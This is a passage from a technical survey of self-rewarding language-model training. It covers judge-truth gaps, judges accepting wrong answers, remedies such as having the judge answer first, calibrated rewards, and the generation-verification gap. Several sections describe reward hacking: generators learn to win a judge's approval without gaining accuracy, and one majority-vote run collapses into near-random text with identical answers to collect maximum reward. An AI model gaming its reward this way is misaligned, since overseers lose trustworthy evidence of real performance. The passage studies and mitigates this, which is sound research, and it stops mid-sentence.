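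The best evidence against the judge's reward is a control that rewarded exact matches with the answer key and kept everything else the same. In the control, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, whereas the judge's reward raised approval by 14 points with no gain in accuracy. The control's accuracy gain was small because the generator, with its reasoning suppressed, could learn little even from a perfect judge.

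*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes a similar control over 150 training steps. Correct labels raised the accuracy of a 1.5B-parameter generator by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), while a judge's reward left it flat. A 0.5B generator made no detectable gain from either, so flat accuracy under a judge's reward doesn't by itself show that the judge is the cause. Judges can also miss obvious errors. A Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted a fluent answer from the 1.5B generator that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

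Training with a judge may also keep improving the generator after the judge's approval begins to diverge from the truth. In 33 of 42 runs, the generator's training accuracy peaked after the point that *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* marks as the onset of hacking.

Even when conditions favour divergence, it doesn't always happen. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed. The judge–truth gap widened from about 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63 in three runs and didn't widen in the other two.

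### How large the gap can get

The judge approves a share $p = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$ of all answers. Subtracting $a$ gives the judge–truth gap in the form stated earlier, and with it a ceiling:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; (1-a)\,\text{FPR} \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The first inequality follows from dropping a term that can only reduce the gap, and the second holds because no rate exceeds 1. So if a generator is right 80% of the time, the gap cannot exceed 0.20, however bad its judge is.

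This bound amounts to saying that a judge can't approve more than 100% of answers, so Zhou goes too far in calling it falsifiable. The version that uses accuracy *before* training could fail, but only if training made the generator worse. The experiments can show how close the gap comes to the bound.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
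|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.91 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.93 |
| 4B, chain-of-thought | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.54 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

When the generator wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought), the gap was between 0.086 and 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative, meaning that the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

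The last column shows that a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the judge is good. With chain-of-thought, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers.

Accuracy can also be low when the model's reasoning isn't suppressed. On the programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length but got only 30% right, and its gap was 0.275 before any training. A hard benchmark isn't enough on its own to produce a large gap, though. Qwen3-4B solved 64% of the harder problems in MATH, and its gap there was 0.086.

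### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the generator's answer still in view, and counted the generator's answer as accepted only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted dropped to 1.2%. Hiding the generator's answer worked about as well on the full test set, where the judge accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

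Zhou concludes that the problem is scoring a shown answer without first committing to one. But the recompute prompt left the verdict to the judge, while the commit-first procedure replaced the verdict with a matching rule, so the rule may account for some of the improvement.

There is a simple reason why independent answering limits false positives. To accept a wrong answer, the judge has to arrive at the same wrong answer by itself, which it can do only when it gets the problem wrong. If $c$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong, then

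$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - c.$$

Qwen3-4B solved these problems with an accuracy of 0.93 when working alone, which puts the ceiling at 0.07.

That figure is surprising beside the generator's 21%, because both come from the same model. The judge probably had room to reason, which the generator's format did not allow. The remedy therefore partly compares an answer given without reasoning to one given after it. A judge would not have that advantage over a generator that already reasons as well as it can.

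The remedy also fails when the judge can't solve the problem. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the 8B judge's gap after best-of-16 selection from 0.378 to 0.227. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. The method needs a final answer to compare, which rules out most open-ended writing.

Using independent answering as the training reward kept the judge's approval from diverging from the truth. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. But the generator's accuracy stayed flat, and the exact-match reward had achieved little more in this setup.

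### A calibrated judge on a changing generator

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against its group's average. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, reads a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. It writes nothing out. To remove position bias, they ask with the options in both orders and average the results to get $\hat p$. The reward is then

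$$r = \sigma\!\left(u \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} + v\right),$$

where the two constants $u$ and $v$ are fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then left alone.

A judge is *calibrated* if, among the answers it scores at 0.8, about 80% are right. The calibration error is the average gap between the mean score and the share correct when answers are sorted into ten bands by score. It was 0.074 over the 25,600 answers the generator wrote during training. The mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the generator's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge was slightly too strict, and there was no sign that the generator was learning to exploit it.

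The generator improved about as much as it would have with the answer key:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge without the special readout | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward matters because Qwen models sometimes improve under reinforcement learning even when the reward means nothing. Solutions became about a quarter longer under both the calibrated judge and the answer key, which suggests the added length was not padding to earn the judge's reward.

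Calibration may not explain why the judge's scores stayed below the truth in this run. The third row comes from a judge built on the same underlying model, with its scores adjusted on the same labels. Its calibration error was nearly twice as large (0.141), yet its scores also stayed below the truth, by 0.09 to 0.13, and its generator also improved. The 1.3-point difference between the two generators is within the noise of a single run. Both runs used a judge about fifteen times the size of the generator, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can judge itself.

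### Self-judging with rubrics

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, tested a judge no larger than the generator, using a frozen copy of the starting model. The judge answers yes or no to criteria that come with each question, such as whether a medical answer gives a particular warning. The method then works out how much each word of the answer contributed to the verdict and divides the reward accordingly.

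For Qwen2.5-1.5B, self-judging did nearly as well as judging by much larger models. The table shows the scores of the trained generators.

| Test | No training | Judged by a frozen copy of itself | Judged by Qwen2.5-7B | Judged by Llama-3.1-8B | Judged by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
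| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

Qwen3-30B also graded these tests, which if anything should have favoured the generator trained on its verdicts, but that generator led by at most 1.4 points.

This is good evidence that a small self-judge can supply a useful signal when somebody else has written the criteria. It is weaker evidence that the judge's approval stayed close to the truth, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues didn't measure the gap between the two. Other language models graded the results against criteria of the same kind. A second grader, from Mistral, confirmed the gains, but Zhou's audit shows that judges from different model families can accept the same wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the only test with known answers, the model scored 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

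The paper presents an answer about malaria drugs as an example of high factual fidelity, but the answer contradicts itself. It states that chloroquine doesn't work against *P. falciparum*, one of the two main malaria parasites it lists, and later that the drug is effective against most strains of malaria. The answer would pass a criterion for distinguishing the parasites. Unless another criterion covers consistency, the contradiction wouldn't lower its score.

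### Limiting the judge's influence

In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on geometry and other mathematics problems without answer labels. The judge is again a frozen copy of the starting model, and it scores correctness, reasoning and use of the picture.

When the judge's score was the only reward, training became unstable and answers grew noticeably longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that a few high-scoring answers dominated the updates. Accuracy on MathVision still rose from 25.0% to 27.3%, but that is seven more right answers out of 304 questions, well within chance. They don't report how often the judge accepted wrong answers, so the instability is consistent with the judge's approval diverging from the truth but doesn't establish it.

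The full method rewards an answer mainly for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question, and uses the judge only to adjust that reward. It reached 30.9% on MathVision. On DynaMath, a larger test with 5,010 questions in groups of ten variants, it raised accuracy from 20.3% to 24.2%, while the judge alone raised it to 21.1%.

The adjustment is much smaller than the paper's description suggests. With the published settings, a judge's score of 0 multiplies the reward by 0.94 and a score of 1 multiplies it by 1.03, a difference of about 10%. The reward before adjustment is the share of eight answers that agree. If two answers have unequal support, the more common one has at least a third more votes (four against three). So the judge can never rank a less common answer above a more common one. It can only change the ranking among answers with equal support, including different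 lines of reasoning that reach the same result.

This limits both the damage a bad judge can do and the benefit of an accurate one. In one failure case from Wu and colleagues, the model kept answering 36 to a geometry problem whose answer is 45, and the judge gave the wrong answer a high score.

On a batch of training-style problems, the answer that the judge ranked highest was right 40.2% of the time before training and 50.3% after, although the judge hadn't changed. Part of this gain came from a better generator. The accuracy of the most common answer rose even more, from 36.3% to 48.6%, so the judge's advantage over it shrank from 3.9 points to 1.7.

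### Which conditions separate these cases

Low generator accuracy makes a large gap possible but doesn't produce one. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on problems that their generator mostly failed. It was right on 17% of these answers, fewer than in Zhou's audit, so the ceiling was 0.83. Yet the judge accepted only 9% to 10% of the wrong answers throughout the 50 steps. It recognized 65% of the right ones, which puts the gap at about 0.02 if one counts scores above 0.5 as approval. (Its probabilities were still too high on average, as the earlier figures of 0.28 and 0.17 show.)

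The obvious difference is that one judge started out accepting about 10% of wrong answers and the other 65%. Zhou proposes a warning score that multiplies this starting false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. The score works for coarse comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, which at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, diverged less than Qwen3-4B. But among the four sizes of Qwen3, the 8B model had the lowest warning score (0.30) and finished with the second-largest gap (0.62). A judge that starts out accepting 44% of wrong answers seems to offer little more protection than one that accepts 65%.

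The best-supported remedy is to have the judge reach its own answer independently of the one it is shown, because Zhou tested this on the same wrong answers that had fooled the ordinary judge. But it may not be necessary. Zhou argues that any reward that scores a shown answer without first committing to its own can be exploited wherever the generator has room to err. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* scores answers this way, yet it held up on both easy and hard problems. It was much larger than its generator and could read full solutions, where an error can show up in more places. A longer run might still have exposed its weaknesses.

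The case for calibration is weaker, because the poorly calibrated judge of the same size didn't diverge either. Still, calibration makes problems easier to notice, since a score meant to be a probability can be checked against a small set of labelled answers. Rubrics narrow what the judge has to decide, but nobody has measured how often a rubric judge approves false claims as its generator trains.

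None of these experiments changes one condition at a time. A direct test would use the calibrated 26B judge in Zhou's loop, first suppressing the generator's reasoning and then allowing it, and log the false-positive rate at every step.

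## The generation–verification gap

How much a model can learn from its own judge depends on both the judge's error rates and the generator's accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 40% of the generator's answers are right, keeping only the accepted answers raises that share to 64%, a gain of 24 points. If 80% are right, the same judge raises the share to 91%, a gain of 11 points. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this gain the *generation–verification gap*. It estimates what a round of training could achieve, which the judge's accuracy alone can't do.

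### The definition

Let $u(x, y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of the answers that generator $\pi$ writes. The judge gives each answer a score $s(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight that is never negative. Reweighting changes the generator's probabilities to

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\; w\big(s(x,y)\big), \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{gap} = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi).$$

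The weight $w$ depends on the training method. Filtering gives 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective behind DPO, corresponds to $w = e^{s/\beta}$.

For a single prompt, a line of algebra turns the gap into

$$\text{gap}_x = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance is taken over the generator's answers to that prompt. So the gap is positive exactly when better answers tend to get larger weights. It also needs the answers to differ in quality. Imagine a model that scores 80% on a test because it always solves four questions in five and never solves the fifth. It has no gap at all, even with a perfect judge, because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between.

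Training must then carry the gain over into the new model. If the new model's average quality is within $\varepsilon$ of the reweighted answers' quality, then

$$J(M_{t+1}) - J(M_t) \ge \text{gap} - \varepsilon.$$

The generation–verification gap is a minimum estimate of what a model can gain, and the gain could be larger if practice on easy problems helped the model with harder ones. Song and colleagues saw gains above the gap in two models, but traced them to better use of the required answer format. The gap is therefore a good estimate of what a model can learn in one round, though not a strict limit.

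A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. To compare models fairly, Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible there:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(\pi_w) - J_x(\pi)}{u_{\max} - J_x(\pi)}\right].$$

Here $J_x$ is the average quality on prompt $x$ and $u_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality.

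### How a judge can stay accurate and teach less

For answers that are simply right or wrong, and a judge that accepts or rejects them, the gap is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy $a$:

$$\text{gap} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{accept}] - a = \frac{a(1-a)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

| Generator accuracy | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
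|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 64% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 91% | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 84% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The judge is equally good in the top two rows, but the gap halves because the better generator leaves fewer wrong answers to remove. If the remaining errors are also harder to spot and the false-positive rate doubles to 0.6, the gap drops to 0.04. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate provides no useful training signal.

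The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR. At 40% accuracy the odds are 2 to 3, and multiplying them by 0.8/0.3 gives 16 to 9, or 64%. A strict judge can therefore give the generator better training data than a judge with better discrimination. A judge that accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.30 and multiplies the odds by 4. A judge that accepts 95% and 50% has a discrimination of 0.45 but doesn't quite double them. However, with a stricter judge, the generator has to write more answers to get the same amount of training data.

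If the filtering is repeated on one question, with training that copies the accepted answers perfectly and a judge whose error rates never change, accuracy climbs from 40% to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97%. The gap falls from 24 points to 19, 10 and 4, even though the judge stays equally accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers left to filter out.

This favourable case assumes that the judge makes independent errors every round. If the judge instead always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round the generator writes only answers that the judge accepts. Both error-rate terms in the formula then equal 1, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 64%. Real judges fall between these cases because some of their errors recur and others vary from one reading to the next.

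### The gap in practice

Song and colleagues measured the gap in more than 20 Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because later training can blur the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. It judged them by multiple choice (the probability of "Correct" against "Incorrect"), by writing an explanation with a verdict or a score, or by comparing answers in a knockout tournament.

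The table shows two of the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, short trivia questions from Natural Questions, and 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The judge answered by multiple choice on the first two tasks and wrote out its reasoning on Sudoku. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the factor by which filtering multiplied the odds of a right answer.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in points | Odds multiplied by |
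|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 76.4% | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Trivia | 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Trivia | 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Sudoku | 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sudoku | 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 | 3.6 |

The gaps on GSM8K are much smaller than in the worked example, partly because the models are weak judges. A strong model also gets many of these questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so filtering its answers can improve little. The published gaps are slightly too high because the researchers used the acceptance thresholds that had worked best.

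Their main finding is that, with a suitable judging method, the relative gap grows with pretraining computation. They conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. With written scores, the relative gap for the Qwen-1.5 family was 3.1% at 1.8 billion parameters, 6.9% at 4 billion, 5.5% at 7 billion and 15.0% at 72 billion, so the rise isn't perfectly steady. The absolute gap shows no clear trend.

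Part of this growth comes from the generator improving. In the worked example, that alone raises the relative gap from 0.40 to 0.57, with no change in the judge. Between the 4B and 72B models, accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, which by the same formula would raise the relative gap by at most about half. The relative gap more than doubled, so the larger model probably does judge better. It is less clear whether this holds for the models that usually enter a self-rewarding loop, because the trend disappeared when Song and colleagues repeated the test on instruction-trained Qwen models.

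Their conclusion that small models can't improve themselves is too broad. Their results support it for written judgments, where Qwen-2 0.5B gained less than one point on GSM8K, but the same model gained up to 4.6 points with multiple-choice judgments. A 0.5B model may be unable to write a sensible critique but still assign a higher probability to "Correct" after a correct answer than after a wrong one.

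Combining judging methods also helped. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points with multiple choice and 2.8 with written scores, but 7.7 when an answer had to pass both. A single judging prompt evidently doesn't use all of a model's ability to judge its answers.

Song and colleagues separated the two roles by having models of one size judge answers from models of another size. The gap widened when they used a larger judge with the same generator and narrowed when they used a larger generator with the same judge, presumably because the larger generator's errors were harder to detect. When a model improves in both roles, its gap can therefore widen or narrow.

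### How soon the gap closes

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using written yes-or-no verdicts. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and in four on MATH. It didn't last noticeably longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

With multiple-choice judging, the 7B model's gap vanished after one round. This fits the worked example, because a multiple-choice score is a fixed probability and so repeats its errors, whereas a written verdict can change each time the model judges the same answer. Song and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they find that multiple choice pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100% in one round, which leaves little variation for the next.

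The generator's answers also became less varied. The researchers measured this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the model was losing right answers that it had previously found only occasionally. If a judge rejects a rare right answer and accepts a common wrong one, training removes the right answer, and no later judge can select it.

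Results with two other judges support this account. Pass@k did not fall when answers were selected using the answer key, but it fell again when a fixed 72B model judged the 7B generator's answers. A more capable judge is therefore not enough to preserve variety if it still accepts some wrong answers.

### Equations for the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole course of such a loop. They measure quality by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives an answer, and treat lower values as better. $U_s$ is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer from the generator, which they call the solver. $U_v$ is the uncertainty of an answer the model selects by writing several, discarding those it scores below a threshold, and keeping the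 one with the highest probability per token (roughly, per word).

They assume that both quantities fall at rates driven by the difference between them:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k\,(U_s - U_v) - b,$$

where $t$ is training time in epochs (passes over the prompts), $\alpha > \beta$, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between $U_s$ and $U_v$ decays exponentially towards $b/k$. The generator's uncertainty follows

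$$U_s(t) = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha - \beta}\Big(1 - e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}\Big), \qquad \delta = U_{s,0} - U_{v,0} - \frac{b}{k}.$$

So most of the improvement comes early, and the final level depends on where both quantities started. Curves of this form fit Phi-4-mini's ten epochs of training well, with $R^2$ above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). The model's accuracy on its training problems also rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% for GSM8K.

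The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Many processes fall quickly and then level off, and an exponential with free constants will fit most of them over ten data points. Training also minimizes $U_v$ directly, so it was bound to fall. Because the selection step favours probable answers, $U_v$ would usually be below $U_s$ even if the model's scores were useless.

The equations also have the odd consequence that a generator that starts out worse can end up better, because a larger gap also drives more improvement in the selected answers. For example, take $b = 0$ and $\alpha = 3\beta$. If $U_s$ starts at 10 and $U_v$ at 6, both end at 4. If $U_s$ starts at 12 instead, with $U_v$ unchanged, both end at 3. It is hard to believe that making a model worse first could improve its final performance, though Sun and colleagues present the benefit of a larger initial gap as a natural result.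 They describe their approach as phenomenological, meaning that the equations summarize the observed curves without deriving them from how the network learns.

In a more informative experiment, they replaced a limited number of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, this raised the final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%. On GSM8K, where the small model already did nearly as well as DeepSeek-V3, it did not improve accuracy (87.9% against 88.7%). Whether the outside answers came early, late or evenly throughout made little difference. Outside answers apparently help when they are clearly better than those the model can select for itself.

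### A proof about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* provides formal guarantees for repeated self-rewarding training, but its reward is the model's own log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, rather than a score the model gives when prompted to judge an answer. The "optimal" answer $y^*$ is therefore the one that has the highest probability under the model.

The paper first proves that a single round can fail. Its measure of a weak start is

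$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^* \mid x)}\right],$$

which is large when the initial model spreads its probability thinly. A model that divides it almost evenly among 1,000 answers has a $\kappa_0$ of nearly 1,000. For some hard problems, whatever self-rewarding algorithm one uses, the chance that the next model gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less is at least of the order of

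$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between. If $n$ is no larger than $\kappa_0$, one round can't be relied on.

The starting model's influence fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the model's most probable answer keeps some minimum probability and stays strictly more probable than any other in every round.

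The theorem predicts that the loop converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With equal weight on the reward and the drift penalty, an exact update squares every probability and rescales the total to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. Accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is.

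The guarantee therefore concerns confidence and internal consistency. It could explain why a loop stabilises instead of drifting, and it implies that answers improve on questions where the answer the model favours is usually right. It has no bearing on whether a model that writes out scores under a judging prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, gets better at scoring.

### Majority vote as the judge

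A majority vote also rewards the model for agreeing with itself, but it counts final answers instead of comparing probabilities. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32 for that problem, and 0 otherwise.

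The gap is easy to calculate for this judge. Keeping only the majority answer leaves each question either entirely right or entirely wrong, so

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the majority vote} - \text{average accuracy of single answers}.$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of two questions. On a third, it is right 30% of the time, and half its answers are the same wrong one. Its average accuracy is 50%, but a majority vote over many of its answers is right on two of the three questions, a gap of about 17 points. Once the model has learned to always give the winning answer, the gap is zero. It now gets the first two questions right every time, but it no longer produces the right answer to the third.

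In the early stages, the method worked about as well as training with the answer key. Shafayat and colleagues tested the model on competition problems outside its training data. At its peak, the self-trained model had roughly twice the average accuracy of the starting model, whichever of three training sets it had used. On two of the sets, MATH and older problems from the American competition AIME, it essentially matched the peak of the model trained with the answer key. (Since Qwen models sometimes improve even under random rewards, some of the early gain may owe nothing to the accuracy of the votes.)

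On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept improving the model. The reward from the vote jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always agree. Training on MATH for more than two passes ended in a similar collapse.

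A gap of zero would have stopped the improvement but not caused the collapse. The model could collapse because it was still rewarded for agreement after the vote had stopped providing useful information, and giving the same answer to every problem was an easy way to produce agreement. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer per problem and accuracy stayed level. With so few problems, it quickly reached agreement on all of them and could gain no more reward by giving them all the same answer.

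They found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. A small labelled set, 1% of DAPO, was enough to pick a good point to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse for at least three passes, even when they chose the problems by the size of the majority vote instead of labels. When they took the votes from the model as it was before this training and kept them fixed, training was stable and reached about the same accuracy. In this setup, then, updating the votes as the model improved did little for accuracy and made training less stable.

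### Judgments that don't lead to improvement

A positive gap is useful only if the model can use its judgments to improve its behaviour, the step that $\varepsilon$ accounts for. In *S³Gym* (2026), language models play seven text-based games, including chess, Minesweeper and Tetris. With each move, the model predicts the immediate reward without seeing the game's true rewards. It then reuses this experience by rereading the raw record, summarising it or training on it, and plays stricter versions of the games.

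In *S³Gym*, summaries helped in games where a few general rules captured the experience, but often did worse than the raw record where success depended on exact details. Training greatly improved performance in some games and made it much worse in others. *S³Gym* concludes that recognizing successful actions is not enough for self-improvement.

This setting is harder than the ones in which Song and colleagues found $\varepsilon$ to be small. Their models were trained and tested on the same kind of question. In a game, a move that was right in one position may be wrong in the next, so training on even a correct judgment can lead the model to a wrong move later. Judging is also harder because the model predicts a move's reward while choosing it and gets no separate chance to check.

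### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for self-judging rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the general form of Sudoku, for example, the number of steps needed to check a filled-in grid grows modestly with its size, while every known solving method can take exponentially longer. But this comparison describes the worst case for large grids and assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested couldn't check even four-by-four grids reliably enough to gain anything from it, though the task only requires confirming that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. They suggest that pretraining exposes models to plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku. If so, the gap depends as much on training as on the difficulty of the task.

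In mathematics, checking is often no easier than solving. A proposed root of an equation takes seconds to check by substitution, but the surest way to check a bare answer to a word problem is to solve the problem again, which is in effect what Zhou's commit-first judge does. A written solution is easier to check than a bare answer because an error may show up in a particular line. The gaps of a few points on GSM8K suggest that models make only limited use of this advantage.

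Code is much easier to check than to write if the checker can run it. Tests can expose a faulty program even when the checker doesn't understand how it works, but then the signal comes from running the tests, not from the model's judgment. A model that only reads the program has to trace what it would do, which can be as hard as writing it. Zhou's 1.7B model gained just two points when it chose among 16 of its own programs by reading them.

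The evidence on factual questions is mixed. Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia, because a model that doesn't know the answer has nothing to check it against, and they found almost none. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models were much better at checking facts than at producing them. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognize each kind of fact before they could recall it. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged recall more than recognition.

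GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. By the formula, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%, a gap of 37 points.

The two findings can both be true because GPT 5.4 judged altered scores that the researchers supplied, whereas the models in Song and colleagues' test judged their own answers. A model that has learned a wrong score will tend both to give it and to accept it, so its false-positive rate on its own mistakes is probably well above 12%. The tests also used different models and judging formats, which may explain part of the difference in results. Davidson and colleagues distinguish these two uses of checking and leave self-improvement methods to later work, so the 37 points don't measure how much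 GPT 5.4 could teach itself.

They also found that judging can lag behind generation when facts change. After they retrained the models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both when judging, so they couldn't separate current answers from outdated ones. The training sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and ordinary text seldom does either.

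Open-ended writing, the original setting for self-rewarding training, is the hardest case to assess. Davidson and colleagues point out that people can recognize great prose without being able to write it, and that language models have preferred a stronger model's answers to their own. But self-rewarding training requires a model to choose among its own answers, which are much closer in quality. Because there is no answer key, the gap can only be measured against a human or model judge's preferences, often GPT-4's.

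By that standard, the 8B loop without judge training in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* probably had a positive gap throughout, since GPT-4 usually rated the judge's top choice above its bottom choice. But that comparison uses the judge's best and worst picks from the starting model's answers, while the gap compares the judge's top choice with an average answer from the current model. One could measure the gap by having each new model write several answers per prompt and asking independent raters to compare the judge's top choice with an answer drawn at random. Repeating this at every iteration would show how much the model could still gain from training on the judge's choices.

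## Judges trained alongside the generator, compared with frozen judges

Updating the judge during training could preserve the generation–verification gap for longer, but only if the judge gets better at scoring the generator's current answers. That requires new labels from a source other than the judge's own scores, which would reinforce its mistakes. In recent experiments, researchers have taken labels from how each answer was produced, comparisons between older and newer answers, human judgments, and tasks with checkable results. When they also trained a generator with a frozen judge, the updated judge usually produced the better generator, by 0.5 to 5 points on their test suites. It is less clear that more accurate judging caused the improvement.

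### Labels that come from how an answer was made

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that a judge can learn from pairs of answers without humans labeling which is better. A model answers a prompt, then writes a slightly different prompt and answers that one too. The second answer may be well written, but it counts as the worse answer to the original prompt because it addresses a different question. The model judges each pair several times and trains on the judgments in which it picked the first answer. Repeating this raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. The researchers did not train a generator alongside the judge.

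*J-Zero*, from August 2026, brings the idea into a loop with three models. The generator and a *challenger*, which writes the tasks, start as copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base in most of the analysis. The judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2, which reads an answer and outputs a number. Each iteration has four stages:

1. The challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the generator scores badly. It loses reward for repetitive or malformed tasks.
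2. The generator answers a pool of new tasks several times each, and the loop keeps the tasks whose scores vary most.
3. The generator trains for 15 steps to raise its scores on those tasks.
4. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to tasks held back from the generator's training.

Half of the judge's training pairs contain the generator's answer and the challenger's answer to the same task. The generator's answer counts as better because the generator has been trained to give good answers, while the challenger has been trained only to write hard tasks. For the other half, the challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the generator solves each one, and the challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than the generator's direct answer. These pairs are meant to show the judge answers slightly above the generator's current level, so that it can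 recognize such answers when the generator starts to write them.

The judge then minimizes

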